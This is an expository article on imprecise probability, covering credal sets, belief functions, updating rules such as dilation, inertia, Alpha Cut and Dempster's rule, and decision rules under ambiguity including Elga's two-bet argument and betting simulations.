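An agent can have exact probabilities for two events and still lack one for their combination. Suppose a traveller needs both a train, which runs with probability 0.7, and a connecting bus, which runs with probability 0.6. In general,

$$\max\{0,\;p(X)+p(Y)-1\}\;\le\;p(X\text{ and }Y)\;\le\;\min\{p(X),\,p(Y)\}$$

so the probability that both run is between 0.3 and 0.6. It is 0.6 if the train always runs when the bus does. It is 0.3 if the bus always runs when the train doesn't, for example because the operator lays it on as a replacement. The probability that at least one runs is between 0.7 and 1.

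Assuming independence gives a probability of 0.42 for both, but the traveller may have no evidence of independence. A precise Bayesian can instead average over a distribution of possible correlations, which also yields a single number. The objection is that any such number assumes a relationship between the two services without evidence for it.

The range of possible probabilities can grow quickly as the number of events increases. A machine that needs ten parts, each of which works with probability 0.95, works with probability 0.60 if the parts are independent. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0.5 to 0.95.

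### Belief functions and possibility measures

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another representation in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides a mass of 1 among sets of states, and mass on a set supports the set as a whole without favouring any state in it. The belief in an event X is the total mass on sets that lie inside X. The plausibility of X is the total mass on sets that overlap X, which equals 1 minus the belief in not-X.

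For Ellsberg's urn, the mass function assigns 1/3 to {red} and 2/3 to {blue, yellow}. Blue then has belief 0 and plausibility 2/3, which match its lower and upper probabilities. Every belief function corresponds to a credal set in this way. The set contains every probability distribution that results from dividing each mass among the states it covers.

The reverse does not hold, as two fair coins with an unknown correlation show. The lower probability of heads is 1/2 for each coin. "At least one head" also has a lower probability of 1/2, because the coins might always match, and "two heads" has a lower probability of 0, because they might never match. Any belief function must satisfy

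$$\text{bel}(X\text{ or }Y)\ge\text{bel}(X)+\text{bel}(Y)-\text{bel}(X\text{ and }Y)$$

which would require 1/2 to be at least 1.

A possibility measure is simpler. It gives each state a number from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1, and the possibility of an event is the highest number among its states. Suppose a traveller gives possibility 1 to a drive of up to 90 minutes, 0.3 to one of 90 to 120 minutes and 0.05 to anything longer. The possibility of a drive over 90 minutes is then 0.3, the larger of 0.3 and 0.05. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives no event a probability above its possibility. In this example, the probability of a drive over 90 minutes is at most 0.3, and that of a drive over 120 minutes is at most 0.05.

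A possibility measure is the plausibility function of a belief function whose mass lies on nested sets. In the example, the mass is 0.7 on drives of up to 90 minutes, 0.25 on drives of up to two hours and 0.05 on all drives. A possibility measure must give at least one state possibility 1, but the highest upper probability of any colour in Ellsberg's urn is 2/3, so no possibility measure fits the urn.

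Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory grades disbelief in whole numbers starting at 0. It has a similar rule, that disbelief in "A or B" equals the smaller of the disbeliefs in A and in B. Go and Anderson found that people tended to average the two instead.

### Expert systems and the return to single probabilities

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, attached a "certainty factor" to each rule because its designers had no practical way to obtain a full joint distribution. They also wanted to let evidence weakly support a diagnosis without strongly supporting its negation.

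Belief functions meet that second need, since the beliefs in X and not-X can add up to less than 1. They also suit evidence about groups. If a test shows only that a bacterium belongs to a certain family, the program can assign the mass to the whole family without dividing it among the species. The system also includes Dempster's rule, a formula for combining evidence from separate sources.

Bayesian networks removed much of the practical objection to probability by reducing how many numbers a designer had to supply. A general belief function can need far more numbers than a joint distribution, because it may put mass on any non-empty set of states. For example, three true-or-false variables have 8 states and 255 non-empty sets of states.

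Networks also handle competing explanations better than separate rules do. In the burglary network, a ringing alarm raises the credence in a burglary to 37%, and news of an earthquake then lowers it to 0.3%. A rule that infers a burglary from an alarm without considering other causes cannot make that correction. Networks also give each event a single probability, so a program can maximize expected utility without another decision rule.

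The designer of a Bayesian network has to supply an exact number for every entry in its probability tables. Credal networks, which Fabio Cozman described in 2000, allow sets of probabilities instead, but exact inference can then be NP-hard even when at most one path connects any two nodes.

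## Learning from evidence with a set of probabilities

An agent with a single distribution learns by conditioning it on the evidence. The usual rule for a credal set does the same to every member. The agent conditions each distribution separately and drops any that gave the evidence a probability of zero, since the formula would then divide by zero. An agent with credal set P that learns E moves to the set

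$$P_E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E)\;:\;p\in P,\;p(E)>0\,\}$$

The rule works well for some coin tosses. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a coin of unknown bias with a beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a tally of imaginary heads and tails that the agent has already seen. After h heads in n real tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{a+h}{a+b+n}$$

In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) use a set of priors from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1). If half the tosses land heads, the interval for the probability of heads on the next toss narrows as follows.

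| Tosses seen | Lowest credence in heads | Highest credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.745 |
| 1,000 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

A set with smaller tallies learns faster. One that runs from Beta(1, 2) to Beta(2, 1) narrows to between 0.495 and 0.505 after only 100 tosses, but it starts between 1/3 and 2/3, which is a strong assumption to make before any tosses.

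### Dilation

Evidence can also widen an interval, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a statement X about which the agent knows nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over the coin's markings, then writes the true one of "X" and "not-X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" showing. How confident should the agent be that it landed heads?

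Before the toss, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 1/2. Let x be the probability that one of these distributions gives to X. The "X" side shows if the coin lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false. The toss does not depend on X, so the probability of seeing "X" is ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½, and

$$p(\text{heads}\mid\text{“X” shows})=\frac{\tfrac12 x}{\tfrac12}=x$$

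If "not-X" shows, the same calculation gives 1 − x. The agent knows nothing about X, so x takes every value from 0 to 1 across the set. Whichever side shows, the agent's credence in heads therefore widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1].

The writing on the coin is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2, though it seems odd that it should matter at all. Someone who was sure of X, for example, would know that the "X" side was heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a group of people who each have a single credence in X. They would all give heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss and disagree afterwards, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

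White's main objection is that the agent knows its credence in heads will soon run from 0 to 1. The reflection principle requires every rational agent's credences to stay the same on average, which is the martingale property of Bayesian updating. By that principle, the agent's credence should run from 0 to 1 already, even though the agent knows that the coin is fair.

Defenders of credal sets reply that every distribution in the set obeys the principle, because x and 1 − x average to 1/2. They add that the two possible later belief states are different sets with the same interval of probabilities for heads. After "X" shows, heads is true exactly when X is true, and after "not-X" shows, heads is true exactly when X is false. If the agent then learns that X is true, it becomes certain of heads in the first case and of tails in the second, so there is no single later state that it could adopt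 early.

The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but dilation still causes a practical problem. Suppose the agent judges bets by their lower expectations and can pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Before the agent sees the coin, the ticket has an expected gain of 10p under every distribution, so the agent buys it. Once the agent has seen either side, the ticket's lower expectation is a loss of 40p, so the agent refuses it. The agent would therefore pay up to 10p to avoid looking. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, fails for this agent. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld sent Good an example of dilation after he published the proof in 1967.

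In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the “Problem” of Dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid dilation, changing the update rule and allowing only sets that cannot dilate. Restricting the sets could force an agent into the kind of unsupported precision that credal sets are meant to avoid. In the painted coin example, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 only if every distribution treats heads as independent of which side shows, and that requires a credence of exactly 1/2 in X.

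### Inertia

An interval can also fail to move at all. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. The agent has no idea which, so its credence that all are green runs from 0 to 1. It then draws a green marble. If q is the prior that one distribution gives to "all green", the new credence is

$$\frac{q}{q+\tfrac{1}{10}(1-q)}$$

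This equals 0 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1, and it rises continuously in between, so it takes every value from 0 to 1. Each distribution with q strictly between 0 and 1 now gives "all green" a higher probability, but the set still covers the same interval. More draws do not narrow it. After six green marbles, a distribution that started at one half has reached 0.999999, while one that started at about one in a million has only reached one half. Rinard points out that the interval would still run from 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles. Leaving out the endpoints does not narrow it either, because the set still contains priors arbitrarily close to 0.

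Peter Walley accepted this result. He thought total ignorance was a trivial state, and that an agent that wants to learn should start from a set that is only close to it. James Joyce accepts the result because he thinks someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also has no settled view about what a run of heads would show. This is hard to believe when there is as much evidence as four billion green marbles.

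Rinard concludes that the interval from 0 to 1 is never the right response to a lack of evidence. If one urn certainly contains only green marbles and a second has unknown contents, the agent should be more confident of drawing green from the first. No distribution in its set can therefore give green from the second urn a probability of 1. The agent should also be more confident of drawing green from an urn of a million marbles, all but one of them green, which rules out probabilities of 0.999999 and above. In the earlier example, if the credence in "all green" ran from 0.00001 to 0.99999, drawing six green marbles would raise its lower end to 0.91.

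Rinard admits that any exact endpoint, such as 0.00001, is arbitrary, and interprets such an interval as ruling out the numbers outside it without endorsing every number inside. Rinard suspects that no formal description of a belief can be both completely accurate and as specific as possible.

### Starting close to ignorance

Walley's near-vacuous set, the imprecise Dirichlet model, seems to allow an agent to start with almost no opinion and still learn from evidence. For a coin, one version contains every beta(a, b) distribution with a + b = 2. The credence in heads on the first toss can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but a single heads narrows it to between 1/3 and 1. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it lies between 0.490 and 0.510.

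An agent with this set can learn because the set's most extreme distributions make strong predictions. A distribution with almost no credence in heads puts nearly all its weight on coins that almost never land heads, and a single heads discredits them. In Rinard's urn, a green marble is possible under both hypotheses, so drawing one discredits neither. The model also assumes more than it appears to, because every distribution in it gives a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two tosses matching.

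*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that this advantage disappears if observations can be wrong. Suppose a sensor misreports 1% of tosses. The probability of ten mistaken reports of heads in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If a distribution's initial credence in heads was 10⁻³⁰, its credence stays close to zero after ten reports of heads, because it makes ten mistakes far more likely than a coin that lands heads. For any finite run of reports, the set contains distributions extreme enough to stay close to their initial credences, so the interval stays at 0 to 1.

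With a single ordinary prior, a small error rate barely changes the conclusions, and statisticians often ignore it. With a near-ignorant set of priors, it can prevent the agent from learning anything. Since almost every real measurement can go wrong, Piatti and colleagues doubt that near-ignorance is usable outside idealized problems, and recommend starting from stronger beliefs.

Excluding extreme initial credences is not enough either. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a set restricted to distributions whose initial credence in heads lies in some middle range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, and which give some weight to every range of biases. Vallinder proves that, whatever the agent observes, its later interval still contains the entire initial interval, because some distributions respond very slowly to evidence. Beta(200,000, 800,000), for example, starts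 at 0.2, and a run of 1,000 heads moves it only to 0.2008. Each beta distribution would eventually converge on the truth, but however many tosses the agent has seen, the set contains another that has barely moved.

The set in the coin table avoids inertia because its tallies add up to only 100, but the agent has no evidence for that limit. Vallinder thinks this is a serious problem for people who adopt credal sets in order to believe only what the evidence supports. If the set must contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, then before any evidence arrives it will span 0 to 1 for every claim that could be true or false, and inertia will affect far more than contrived examples with coins and urns. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that an agent's beliefs could then depend on whether it became aware of new possibilities before or after it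 received the evidence.

*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that a large class of credal sets does not suffer from inertia. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) proposes constraints on the set as a whole to deal with both inertia and violations of reflection.

### The Alpha Cut rule

The usual rule treats a distribution that gave the evidence a probability of zero very differently from one that gave it a probability of one in a trillion: it drops the former and keeps the latter on equal terms with the rest. Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, identifies such discontinuities as a weakness and introduces a rule without them. Under this rule, now known as Alpha Cut, the agent chooses a number α between 0 and 1. After learning E, it drops every distribution for which

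$$p(E)<\alpha\,\max_{p'\in P}p'(E)$$

and conditions the rest.

In Rinard's urn, the distribution that assigns probability 1 to "all green" also assigns probability 1 to drawing a green marble. With α at 0.75, the agent therefore drops every distribution that assigned green a probability below 0.75, which means every one with a prior below 0.72 for "all green". After conditioning, the remaining distributions assign "all green" probabilities from 0.96 to 1. The agent thus goes from total ignorance to near-certainty after seeing one green marble, whereas an agent with a single prior of 1/2 would have reached 0.91.

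Peden and colleagues found that this fast early learning can then stall. Suppose the set contains every beta distribution, α is 0.75 and a coin lands heads 200 times. The first toss narrows the interval for the probability of heads from 0–1 to 0.75–1, and the next 199 do not change it. On each new toss, the best distribution gives heads a probability of 1, so distributions that give it 0.75 still survive, and some of those are so concentrated that conditioning barely changes them. An agent with the single prior Beta(1, 1) would give heads a probability of 0.995 after the same 200 tosses.

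The stall comes from cutting after every toss. A single cut based on all 200 tosses would avoid it, leaving an interval of about 0.9986 to 1, since 0.9986²⁰⁰ is about 0.75. There is still another problem, because the agent's conclusion depends on whether the evidence arrives in one batch or in pieces, which it wouldn't under ordinary conditioning.

Alpha Cut can also reject reasonable hypotheses on very little evidence. With α at 0.75, a single toss landing heads is enough to eliminate a distribution on which the coin is fair, and even Beta(70, 30), which gave heads a probability of 0.7. A lower α would keep the fair-coin distribution, but even with α at 0.5, one roll of a die of unknown bias would eliminate the hypothesis that the die is fair. Defenders could say that the agent is only selecting the best predictors, not judging the others to be wrong. Peden and colleagues reply that it is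 then unclear how the remaining set relates to what the agent believes.

They also show that the rule can produce intervals that contradict each other. In their version, the agent makes a separate cut for each event it is considering. Starting from the set in the coin table, after three heads and one tails its credence in heads on the next toss runs from 0.736 to 0.981, and its credence in tails from 0.721 to 0.962. The lower ends add up to more than 1. If a ticket that pays £1 on heads and another that pays £1 on tails cost 60p each, the agent buys both and loses 20p for certain. This objection depends on the separate cuts. One cut based on the observed tosses would leave a single set, and the lower ends of its intervals for heads and tails would never add up to more than 1.

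Even then, an agent that uses Alpha Cut can accept a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss. One defence is that the agent should judge the series as a whole instead of each bet separately. But it must then remember its earlier bets, which a standard Bayesian does not need to do.

### Calibration

Peden and colleagues prefer a method they call Calibration, which comes from the philosophers Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson. It bases credences directly on known frequencies. If all an agent knows about a swan's colour is that 60% to 70% of swans are white, its credence that the swan is white is the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. If the agent then learns that the swan is Australian and that almost no Australian swans are white, the more specific figure replaces the general one. Kyburg used the resulting intervals as credences. Williamson also uses the principle of maximum entropy to help choose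 a single distribution within them.

For a coin of unknown bias, the agent uses a confidence interval, a standard tool of classical statistics. It starts with every bias from 0 to 1 and rules out those that make the data too surprising. At a significance level of γ, it keeps a bias if a result at least as extreme in the same direction would have a probability of at least γ/2. With γ at 0.5, one toss landing heads gives the interval 0.25 to 1, which still includes a fair coin. After 292 heads in a row, the interval is 0.995 to 1, and after 146 heads in 292 tosses it is 0.479 to 0.521. With calibration, the agent can therefore start from complete ignorance and still learn. Scientists would normally set γ much lower, at 0.05 or 0.01, which gives wider intervals.

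*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* argues that people who want beliefs to reflect only the evidence can use Kyburg's approach to avoid inertia. The approach's reliance on frequencies is also a limitation, because an agent with no informative statistics about a question is left with the interval from 0 to 1. Because Calibration departs from conditioning, it shares Alpha Cut's vulnerability to bets spread over time. Peden and colleagues recommend Calibration over Alpha Cut, but not over standard Bayesianism in every respect.

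### Dempster's rule

Belief functions, which assign mass to sets of states, have their own method of learning. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from another and assigns the product to the states that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they add up to 1:

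$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Here A is any non-empty set of states, and K is the total conflict.

In Ellsberg's urn, the mass is 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {blue, yellow}. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, which puts a mass of 1 on {red, blue}. Dempster's rule then gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue exactly 2/3. Conditioning every distribution in the corresponding credal set instead gives red a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1, depending on how many of the other 60 balls are blue.

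*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that Dempster's rule always gives bounds at least as tight as those from conditioning every distribution. Tighter bounds are not necessarily better supported by the evidence. In the urn example, the rule's answer of 1/3 is right only if there were no yellow balls to begin with, and the agent has not learned that. Alpha Cut with α at 1 would also give 1/3, because it would keep only the distribution that made "not yellow" certain.

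The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to the rule. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The products are as follows.

| | Concussion, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

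Conflict between the doctors' diagnoses accounts for 0.9999 of the total. The rule discards this share and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, although both doctors thought this very unlikely.

The result follows from taking each doctor's zeros literally. One doctor has ruled out concussion and the other has ruled out meningitis, so if neither can be mistaken, only a tumour is left. Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from likelihoods with the same zeros. But such strong disagreement is a reason to doubt the doctors, and Dempster's rule discards that information when it rescales.

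A common remedy is to discount the sources before combining them. If the agent trusts each doctor 90%, it multiplies that doctor's masses by 0.9 and puts the other 0.1 on the set of all three diagnoses. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 0.47 in meningitis, 0.47 in concussion and 0.01 in a tumour, and leaves 0.05 uncommitted.

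## Choosing an action with a set of probabilities

When an agent has a credal set, expected utility alone does not determine what it should do, because each option has a range of expected utilities and these ranges often overlap. Theorists have proposed several decision rules for such cases, and they give different answers even for a single coin toss.

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can choose a ticket that pays 1 unit of utility on heads, a ticket that pays 1 unit on tails, or 0.4 units for certain. If the probability of heads is p, these options have expected utilities of p, 1 − p and 0.4. Each ticket's expected utility can therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

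### The main rules

- Worst-case rule: choose the option with the highest lower expectation. The agent takes the 0.4, because either ticket might be worth only 0.3.
- Best-case rule: choose the option with the highest upper expectation. The agent takes a ticket, which might be worth 0.7.
- Hurwicz's rule: give the lower expectation a weight w and the upper expectation a weight 1 − w, then choose the option with the highest total. A ticket scores 0.7 − 0.4w, so the agent takes the 0.4 only if w is at least 0.75.
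- E-admissibility: an option is permissible if at least one distribution in the set makes it best. The 0.4 is not permissible, because one of the tickets is worth at least 0.5 whatever p is.
- Maximality: an option is permissible unless some rival is better under every distribution in the set. All three options pass. The heads ticket is worse than 0.4 if p is 0.3, and the tails ticket is worse if p is 0.7.

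Leonid Hurwicz published his rule in 1951. E-admissibility comes from Isaac Levi and maximality from Peter Walley. The airport traveller in an unfamiliar city could not tell whether A120 was better than A1440. Under the worst-case rule, the traveller would choose A1440 and leave a day ahead. E-admissibility and maximality would permit either plan.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also describes interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its upper expectation is below some rival's lower expectation. This rule is very permissive. An agent that knew nothing about which of two states held could choose an option that paid 1 in the first state and 3 in the second, even if another option paid 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

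In *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information*, Jansen and Rodemann (2026) use almost the same example as the coin to show that E-admissibility cannot be determined by comparing options two at a time. An agent choosing only between the heads ticket and the 0.4 may take the 0.4, which is better when p is 0.3. It may also take the 0.4 over the tails ticket. The 0.4 becomes impermissible only when both tickets are available. Maximality, by contrast, depends only on comparisons between pairs of options.

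A computer can check whether an option is E-admissible or maximal by solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem with fast solution methods. This works when there are finitely many states and options and the credal set is defined by bounds on expectations. The test for E-admissibility is to find a single distribution in the set under which the option has at least as high an expected utility as every rival. For maximality, the distribution can differ from rival to rival. Jansen and Rodemann describe an intermediate rule that limits how far apart those distributions can be.

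Both rules often permit several options, so the agent may need another way to choose among them. Sometimes the set of options is useful in itself. Jansen and Rodemann give the example of a program that labels new data with its own predictions and adds some of the newly labeled items to its training set. Under maximality, it could add every permissible item at once.

### Tossing a coin between the bets

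Suppose the agent can also toss a second coin, which it knows to be fair, to decide which ticket to take. The expected utility of this mixed bet is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.

| Rule | Permissible at first | Permissible with the mixed bet |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.4 | mixed bet |
| Best-case | either ticket | either ticket |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.5 | either ticket | either ticket, mixed bet |
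| E-admissibility | either ticket | either ticket, mixed bet |
| Maximality | all three | either ticket, mixed bet |

The mixed bet beats the 0.4 under every distribution, so maximality now excludes the 0.4 as well. This generalizes to any finite list of options and any credal set that includes its endpoints and all weighted averages of its members. If no distribution in the set makes an option best, then by the minimax theorem from game theory, some random mixture of the other options beats it under every distribution in the set. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore agree when the agent can randomize freely among its options.

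A worst-case agent finds the mixed bet attractive only until the fair coin lands, as with Raiffa's coin toss for Ellsberg's urn. After that, the agent would swap its ticket for the 0.4.

### Axioms for the worst-case rule

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms that an agent satisfies exactly when it follows the worst-case rule for some credal set. The agent ranks acts. An act gives a lottery with known probabilities in each state, and a constant act gives the same lottery in every state. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives act f's lottery with probability α and act g's with probability 1 − α.

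- Order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: if the agent finds what f gives at least as good as what g gives in every state, then f ≿ g.
- Certainty independence: for any constant act c and any α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≿ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)c ≿ αg + (1 − α)c.
- Uncertainty aversion: if f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f.
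- Non-triviality: the agent strictly prefers some act to another.

An agent that satisfies them has a utility function u and a credal set P such that

$$f\succsim g\iff \min_{p\in P}\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))\;\ge\;\min_{p\in P}\sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Here u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s.

The crucial change from the standard theory is a weaker independence axiom. The agent is indifferent between the heads ticket and the tails ticket. Under full independence, it would remain indifferent if each were mixed with the tails ticket. Mixing the tails ticket with itself changes nothing, so the agent would also be indifferent between the mixed bet and either ticket. Certainty independence covers only mixtures with a constant act, which cannot offset a bet's risk, so the agent may value the mixed bet at 0.5 and each ticket at 0.3. Hurwicz's rule violates uncertainty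 aversion if w is below 0.5, because each ticket then scores higher than the mixed bet.

The set P in the theorem comes from the agent's choices and need not match its evidence. An agent that knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7 might act as if the range were 0.4 to 0.6, and it would still satisfy every axiom. An observer could not tell from its choices alone whether it had narrower beliefs or was less cautious.

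### The smooth model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model in 2005 that separates beliefs from caution. The agent assigns a weight μ(p) to each distribution and transforms each expected utility with an increasing function φ before averaging:

$$V(f)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,\varphi\Big(\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))\Big)$$

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with a higher-order distribution. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes not knowing which distribution is right, much as an agent with concave utility dislikes risk.

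Suppose the agent gives equal weight to p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. If φ is linear, either ticket is worth as much as a certain 0.5. The value falls to 0.479 if φ(x) is the square root of x, and to 0.390 if φ(x) = −1/x². Only an agent with the last φ would take the certain 0.4 over a ticket. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the value approaches the worst case of 0.3.

The smooth model therefore allows degrees of caution that the worst-case rule does not. A worst-case agent with the full range would accept 0.31 for certain instead of a ticket that might be worth 0.7. But the smooth model requires a weight for every distribution, and people often adopt credal sets because they think the evidence does not justify such weights.

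### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga thinks that no decision rule for credal sets is acceptable. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines an agent that cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally. Someone offers it bet A and then, straight afterwards, bet B. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
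| Both | +5 | +5 |

The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, and it learns nothing about the coin between the offers. Elga's main premise is that a rational agent would not refuse both bets, since accepting both guarantees $5. An agent with a single credence in heads never refuses both, because at least one always has a positive expected gain. Bet A does if the credence is below 0.6, and bet B does if it is above 0.4.

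Elga's example uses a credence in rain from 10% to 80%, but the argument works for any interval if the stakes are adjusted. For a coin with p between 0.3 and 0.7, each bet on its own has an expected gain between −2.5 and 7.5. E-admissibility and maximality make each bet optional, so an agent may refuse A using one distribution and then refuse B using another. Levi accepted this consequence and saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions.

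Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both:

- The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its interval. But if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it is strange that it should justify exact betting prices.
- Refusing bet A could narrow the agent's interval for heads to between 0.6 and 0.7, making B attractive. The agent would then be changing its mind about the coin without any new evidence. By the same logic, putting on a raincoat should make someone more confident of rain.
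- The agent could plan to accept B if it refuses A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. But once it has refused A, bet B offers exactly the same money as it would if A had never existed. Elga argues that an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences, although two such agents might have different credences on the same evidence. The objection to plans also applies to resolute choice, so anyone who accepts resolute choice already has a reply to it.

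### Elga's correction and the replies

Elga's paper wrongly listed the worst-case rule among those that permit refusing both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that it escapes the argument, and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule. A worst-case agent would refuse either bet if it were the only one, but an agent that looks ahead can work out what it will do about B. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the reasoning in a table. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, the lower expectations are:

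| | Then accepts B | Then refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Has accepted A | 5 | −2.5 |
| Has refused A | −2.5 | 0 |

The agent will accept B if it has accepted A and refuse B if it has refused A. Its first decision is therefore between a certain 5 and a certain 0, so it accepts both bets. Once it holds A, it accepts B because B removes the risk in A, not for the sake of following a plan.

Chandler proves this for any interval, assuming that the agent remembers its choices, knows its own beliefs and is sure it will choose rationally later. If the lower probability of heads is above 0.4, an agent that has refused A will accept B. If it is 0.4 or less, the lower expectation is at most 0 for refusing A and at least 5 for accepting it.

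Chandler leaves the best-case rule open, but similar reasoning settles it. If the upper probability of heads is above 0.4, an agent that has refused A will take B. If it is 0.4 or lower, the agent gets nothing by refusing A, while accepting A has an upper expectation of at least 5. Mahtani also notes that Hurwicz's rule can handle the two bets this way.

An agent that looks ahead can still refuse both bets if its rule leaves the later choice open. Suppose an agent that uses E-admissibility expects to accept B with probability 0.5, whatever it does about A. If p is 0.7, the expected gain is 1.25 from accepting A and 3.75 from refusing it, so refusing A is permissible. Refusing B is then permissible too, because B has an expected loss of 2.5 if p is 0.3. Chandler shows that maximality and interval dominance have the same problem. One remedy is to use the worst-case rule to choose among the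 E-admissible options. In this example, the agent would then accept both bets.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality. One assumption they question is that a rational agent never makes a sequence of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another it could have made. As a reason to doubt this assumption, Chandler notes that the agent chooses about bet A and later about bet B, and is never offered a choice between taking both and taking neither. Elga gives no further argument for the assumption and asks readers to imagine the case and agree.

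Mahtani argues for a stronger version of Elga's objection. She claims that someone with an imprecise credence will bet in an unstable and unpredictable way, and so cannot reliably predict whether they will accept bet B. This is a more serious problem for people than for a program that always applies the same rule to the same set.

Elga points out that, with this correction, the worst-case rule can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the painted-coin example. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, finds that ambiguity aversion over a series of choices is hard to make sense of under newer rules discussed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud.

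Elga also corrected his original claim that the midpoint rule makes an agent bet as if it had precise credences, after Moss found a counterexample. Suppose, as a simple case, that an agent has no idea which of three horses will win. Its probability for each horse ranges from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5, so it would pay 45p for a ticket that pays £1 if that horse wins. It would then spend £1.35 on the three tickets and win exactly £1.

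### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

Elga's argument concerns what an agent might do in one carefully chosen case, while simulations can show how the rules perform over many bets. In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis tested agents on a coin whose bias they had to learn. In each game, the agent sees four tosses and can bet on the fifth or abstain. A bet on heads costs a random price d between 0 and 1, a bet on tails costs 1 − d, and either pays 1 if it wins. The agent remembers every toss, so it has seen nine by the time of its second bet.

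Each test consisted of 1,000 games with one coin, whose probability of landing heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. All agents faced the same tosses and prices. The standard Bayesian agent started with the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and maximized expected utility. Each imprecise agent started with a set of beta priors, updated every prior in the set by conditioning, and used one of nine decision rules.

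Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis report in their summary, *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, that the flat-prior agent earned more on average across the five coins than any imprecise agent. Some imprecise agents matched it on particular coins, but all did worse on the strongly biased ones. The flat-prior agent was also the least likely to be in debt. Cautious agents avoided some losing bets but missed early winnings that would have covered later losses.

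Radzvilas and colleagues then ran 1,000 tests per coin to compare these agents with others that used Dempster's rule. The table shows the average number of bets of each kind per test when the chance of heads was 0.9. "Optimist" is a version of Hurwicz's rule that gives the upper expectation a weight of 3/4.

| Agent | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 898.9 | 101.1 | 0 |
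| Credal set, Optimist | 868.6 | 131.4 | 0 |
| Credal set, worst-case | 830.4 | 92.9 | 76.7 |
| Dempster's rule, Optimist | 868.4 | 131.6 | 0 |
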